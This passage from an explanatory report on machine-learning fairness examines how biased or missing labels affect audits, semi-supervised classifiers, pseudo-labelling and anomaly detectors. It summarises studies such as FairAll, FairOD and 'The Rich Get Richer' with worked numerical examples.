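The first method overstates the rate because most investigated people had been flagged. Infairness understates it because the regression uses the tip-offs to estimate that 30 percent of unflagged people are real cases, when the true figure is 4.4 percent. Adding unlabelled people doesn't help, since the regression applies the same mistake to all of them.

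An auditor can correct for unequal selection if everyone's chance of being investigated is known and is never zero. Suppose officials had picked the 100 unflagged people at random. Each would represent 900 people, and each investigated flagged person would represent 20. If four of the 100 were real cases, the estimated true positive rate would be 63 percent, but with three it would be 69 percent and with five 57 percent. The correction removes the bias but leaves a very imprecise estimate, so the auditor would need to investigate many more unflagged people. The correction can't be used for tip-offs, because nobody knows how likely a given person was to be reported.

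The trusted labels don't have to come from a simple random sample. Gao and Gronsbell note that Infairness remains valid if the auditor draws a fixed number of people at random within each group, so the auditor can sample more heavily from a small group. It would not be valid if the auditor re-examined only the labels that confident learning flags. Confident learning selects labels that are likely to be wrong, so checking them can help correct a dataset but can't replace a random sample of it.

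Some agencies may already have the start of a trusted sample in their files. Rotterdam's files, for example, mixed random checks with tips and themed investigations. An agency that recorded why each investigation began could pick out the random checks. It would still have to re-examine the findings, including the cases its investigators had closed as clean, because investigators can miss things in randomly chosen cases too.

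## Do methods that rely less on labels treat groups more fairly?

Relying less on doubtful labels reduces the influence of officials' past mistakes on a model. In several experiments, this helped the groups that the labels had disadvantaged. But groups also differ in size, in how accurately the data describe them and in how similar their members are. These differences can lead even a method that uses no labels to treat groups unequally.

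### When fairness improves accuracy

Researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. If a developer requires a model to select every group at the same rate, there are fewer decision rules to choose from, and the best of them usually matches the labels less well. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) object that this argument measures accuracy against labels that may be biased.

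In the earlier audit example, groups A and B each have 300 real cases among 1,000 people, but officials have recorded all of group A's cases and only 180 of group B's. A model that flags only the recorded cases agrees with every record but misses 120 real cases in group B. A model that flags all 600 real cases selects the groups equally and is right about everyone, but it disagrees with 120 of the 2,000 records. Measured against the records, the fairer model therefore appears 6 percentage points less accurate than the other, although it is actually 6 points more accurate.

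To test this, Wick and colleagues needed both correct and biased labels for the same people. They simulated some data. They also took COMPAS, treated its re-arrest labels as correct, and changed some of them depending on the person's group. In the COMPAS test data, they evened out the groups' re-arrest rates. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the correct labels. This advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

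One of these classifiers used unlabelled people to enforce fairness. Its training minimised

prediction loss on labelled people + λ × (average score in group A − average score in group B)²

where λ sets the weight of the second term and the two averages cover unlabelled people. The second term needs group labels but no outcomes.

Using data on people without labels helps when the labelled sample is unrepresentative. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in a group are suitable for a job, but the training sample omits half of those 30, leaving 15 suitable people and 70 others. To select 30 percent of these 85 people, a model has to select all 15 suitable people and about ten others. In the full population, the same rule selects all 30 suitable people and about ten others, which is about 40 percent of the group. Wick and colleagues saw this kind of over-selection when they removed positive examples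 of one group from the training data. Two methods that enforced fairness on the labelled sample disadvantaged the other group, while the semi-supervised classifier kept the selection rates almost equal.

These results depend on the groups having equal true rates. When the researchers kept the real difference between groups in the COMPAS test data, enforcing fairness lowered accuracy when the added label bias was small and helped only once the bias was large enough. Equal selection rates also help only if the model selects the right people. If it picked 120 extra people at random from the 820 in group B without a record, its errors would rise from 120 to about 205.

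### Learning from rejected applicants

Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw it Away!*, studied decisions that create their own labels. A university, for example, sees the grades only of students it admits, and those grades may understate one group's potential. Their method, FairAll, works as follows:

1. Train a network on unlabelled people, such as everyone who finished school that year. The network compresses each person's features into a short list of numbers, then reconstructs the features from that list and the person's group. Because the network receives the group separately, the list has less need to contain it.
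2. Decide on a batch of applicants, giving everyone some chance of admission.
3. Observe the grades of those admitted, and update the network with the data on both admitted and rejected applicants.
4. Train the decision rule on the compressed lists and return to step 2.

The researchers ran 200 rounds on three real datasets, starting from a policy that labelled only 10 to 18 percent of people. In the table, the return is the average gain from decisions per 100 people, measured using the recorded labels. The gap is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, in percentage points.

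| Method | COMPAS: return | gap | Credit: return | gap | Health care: return | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAll | 6.2 | 10.4 | 20.3 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| FairAll without step 1 | 5.1 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Labelled people only, with a fairness constraint | 3.6 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Labelled people only, no constraint | 4.6 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 19.1 |

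FairAll had a much smaller gap than the unconstrained method on two of the datasets, with little or no loss of return. Its advantage over the constrained method was mostly a higher return. Their gaps differed by only 0.4 to 2.0 points, with standard deviations between runs of 0.7 to 1.6 points. Step 1 raised the return slightly but did not consistently narrow the gap over the whole process. In the last 75 rounds on COMPAS, however, the average gap was 4.3 points with step 1 and 7.8 without it.

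Nobody knows the true outcomes in these datasets. In a simulation where potential was known, FairAll's return was lower than the unconstrained method's when measured with the recorded labels, but about the same when measured with the true labels. This agrees with Wick and colleagues' result, but Rateike and colleagues also assume that potential is equally distributed across groups.

Chang and Wiens (2024) later applied a similar idea to medical tests in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. They studied records that count untested patients as healthy, although doctors test some groups less often than others. Their algorithm estimates labels for the untested patients as it trains. On simulated data and a sepsis task, it narrowed the performance gap between groups and ranked patients at least as accurately as the comparison methods.

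### Neutral features and biased labels

The evidence on features learned without labels is mixed. *Fairness in machine learning*, a 2026 survey by de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, cites a 2024 study in which self-supervised learning often improved fairness between groups with a small loss of accuracy. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) reports that performance on skin conditions still differed by age and sex, though the researchers doubted that learning without labels had caused this.

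Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Fair Representation Learning with Unreliable Labels* that even features designed to hide a person's group can lead to unfair predictions. They flipped labels in the income dataset Adult at rates that depended on sex, learned features in several ways, and usually trained a classifier on the flipped labels. In the original labels, the shares of men and women with a high income differ by 20 percentage points. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original labels and the gap between men and women in its predictions.

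| Method | Accuracy, 10% flipped | Gap | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned without labels | 81.7% | 20 | 75.4% | 42 |
| Neutral features learned with the flipped labels | 82.5% | 19 | 77.7% | 49 |
| Zhang and colleagues' neutral features | 82.5% | 18 | 74.8% | 33 |
| Zhang and colleagues' inferred labels | 82.7% | 17 | 80.9% | 19 |
| CORES², a general method for noisy labels | 78.2% | 18 | 79.4% | 20 |

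At 40 percent, the classifier that used features learned without labels showed a gap twice the true one, because it was still trained on biased labels. Using those labels to choose the features made the gap even larger. Developers who want neutral features, which hide a person's group, usually also require them to predict the label so that they keep useful information. These two requirements conflict if the label depends on the group. Zhang and colleagues report that the features can then become "random or degenerated" and lose their connection to the true outcome.

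Their remedy keeps a second set of features that does contain group information. The model uses this set to estimate which records reflect prejudice, then infers a corrected label. This worked well on Adult, but CORES², which has no fairness objective, did almost as well. On COMPAS with 40 percent of labels flipped, the remedy left a gap of 22 points, compared with 23 for features learned without labels and 15 in the original data.

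### When pseudo-labels help some groups more than others

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as the label for an unlabelled example, as in DivideMix. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) point out in *The Rich Get Richer* that pseudo-labels are most accurate for groups the model already serves well. Training on them reinforces correct answers for those groups and wrong answers for others.

To measure this, they compare three models: one trained on the few labelled examples, one that also uses unlabelled examples, and an ideal one trained with correct labels for everything. For each group,

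benefit ratio = (semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy)

If the baseline is right 60 percent of the time and the ideal model 80 percent, a semi-supervised accuracy of 75 percent gives a ratio of 0.75. An accuracy of 55 percent gives −0.25, which means the unlabelled data worsened predictions for the group.

The theory compares the gain from more data with the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. If n of a group's N examples have labels, and a share e of all N labels is wrong after the model has filled in the rest, the ratio is roughly

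1 − e / ( √(2 ln(4/δ)/n) − √(2 ln(4/δ)/N) )

where δ is the chance that the error limits behind the formula fail. With 100 labelled examples out of 10,000 and δ at 5 percent, the expression in brackets is about 0.27. A group for which the baseline errs 5 percent of the time then has a ratio of about 0.81, and one for which it errs 30 percent of the time has a ratio of −0.11. The formula compares upper limits on error, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

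In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 25 correct labels per class, unlabelled pictures steadily improved accuracy on cars but left it low on dogs. When dogs had only 12 labels, accuracy on dogs fell. The researchers also ran tests on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. They divided the comments into eight groups by toxicity and by which people the comments mentioned (Asian, Black, Latino or white). The table gives benefit ratios as percentages.

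| Training data | Average ratio | Lowest | Highest | Groups made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 12% | −14% | 29% | 3 |
| 400 labels, labelled comments balanced | 13% | −11% | 34% | 2 |
| 400 labels, all comments balanced | 14% | −7% | 41% | 1 |
| 800 labels, all comments balanced | 15% | 4% | 25% | 0 |

With unbalanced data, the ratio for comments mentioning Black people was 22 percent for toxic comments and −8 percent for harmless ones. The model therefore caught more toxic comments but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The pattern was reversed for comments mentioning white people. Balancing the data and adding labels reduced the differences without lowering the average benefit, although the researchers call these tests preliminary.

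*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) warns that if a minority group has few trusted labels and many inaccurate pseudo-labels, training effectively ignores the trusted ones. Correct labels can greatly narrow the gap between groups. In *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), training a face classifier on a labelled collection reduced the difference in its accuracy between men and women from 49 to 26 points. Further training on another labelled mixture reduced it to below 1 point, though that mixture included photographs from the same collection as the test images.

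### Why small groups can look suspicious

Anomaly detection doesn't use labels, so it cannot learn officials' prejudices from them, but it searches for people who are rare. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warned that such methods may flag minorities significantly more often because they learn what is normal mostly from the majority. *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) adds that features such as a postcode can make a minority stand out even when the method isn't given group membership. If investigators then check mostly flagged people, their findings can become biased labels for a later supervised model.

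In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers, then deleted up to 80 percent of one group at random. Isolation forest flagged the smaller group far more often and produced more false positives there, because its random cuts isolate people more quickly when few others are nearby.

Local outlier factor, another common detector, did the opposite. It flagged the smaller group less often and wrongly flagged more people in the larger one. This detector compares a person's distance from their nearest neighbours with the distances around those neighbours. Everyone in the smaller group was far apart, so the true outliers there stood out less. Because the two methods measure unusualness differently, the choice between them alone determined which group had more people wrongly flagged.

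A detector can also treat groups of equal size differently. When Ding and colleagues made one group's measurements noisier in simulations, all four detectors became less fair to that group if the true outliers were scattered. They conclude that biased data is only part of the problem, because groups can naturally differ in how spread out they are. Simulations can't show how often this happens in practice, but *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) found differences between groups in real scans. Every detector was more likely to mark normal tissue as abnormal in older people, and rated male brains as more anomalous than female ones. These differences generally shrank as the detectors became more accurate.

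Some detectors compress each person's data, reconstruct it, and flag people whose reconstruction is poor. Their training usually minimises the average error, which gives a small group little weight. If a group makes up 5 percent of the data, a change that raises its error by 10 and lowers everyone else's by 1 still reduces the average by 0.45. In Ding and colleagues' simulations, a detector of this type also flagged the smaller group too often.

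FairOD trains an outlier detector to flag groups at similar rates while keeping, as far as possible, an ordinary detector's ranking of people within each group. Keeping the ranking discourages the detector from equalising the rates by flagging people at random. But it assumes that the ordinary detector ranks people correctly within each group, which nobody can verify without outcomes. In Ding and colleagues' tests, FairOD performed well with unequal group sizes. It produced more false positives in one group when some of that group's members had misreported their group and related details, which split the group into many small clusters.

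### What fairness means without outcomes

Equal opportunity and equalized odds require true outcomes, so researchers have proposed other fairness definitions for unsupervised learning. *Towards Fair Unsupervised Learning* (Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov, 2022) describes equal cost, balance and individual fairness, while de Bodt and colleagues emphasise neutral features.

| Definition | Requirement | Possible problem |
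|---|---|---|
| Equal cost | Every group has the same average reconstruction error or distance from its cluster centres | The lost details may matter more for one group |
| Balance | Every cluster has the same mix of groups | A form of a disease may really be more common in one group |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar results | Someone has to decide which similarities count |
| Neutral features | The features don't reveal a person's group | A doctor may need that information |

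Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov found differences in average cost between groups, some of them substantial, on several datasets. One remedy is to minimise the highest group cost instead of the overall average. They prefer an adjustable compromise,

(1/α) × ln( Σ w_k × exp(α × z_k) )

where z_k is the average cost for group k and w_k is usually the group's share of the data. If 90 percent of people have a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 3, the average is 1.2 and the highest is 3. The formula gives about 1.5 when α is 1, moves towards 1.2 as α approaches zero and towards 3 as α grows. Choosing α means deciding how much extra cost the majority should bear to help the worst-served group.

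Medicine has no agreed definition of fairness either. THUNDER's *Paper accepted in Journal of Biomedical Informatics!* (2026), a research project's announcement of a review by Adouani, Annane and Chelly Dagdia, calls fairness in unsupervised healthcare AI "conceptually unsettled". The review sorts existing definitions into five families, some of them incompatible, and finds that researchers often choose one without linking it to a clinical goal. For example, balanced clusters might suit a hospital that wants to share places in a programme evenly, but would be a poor choice for discovering forms of a disease that affect mostly women.

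Requiring the same mix of students in every cluster would also have defeated the purpose of the Dutch student-grant audit. Its clusters were informative because their estimated shares of students with a non-European background differed widely. Balancing them would have removed that pattern without changing how the agency's rule treated students.
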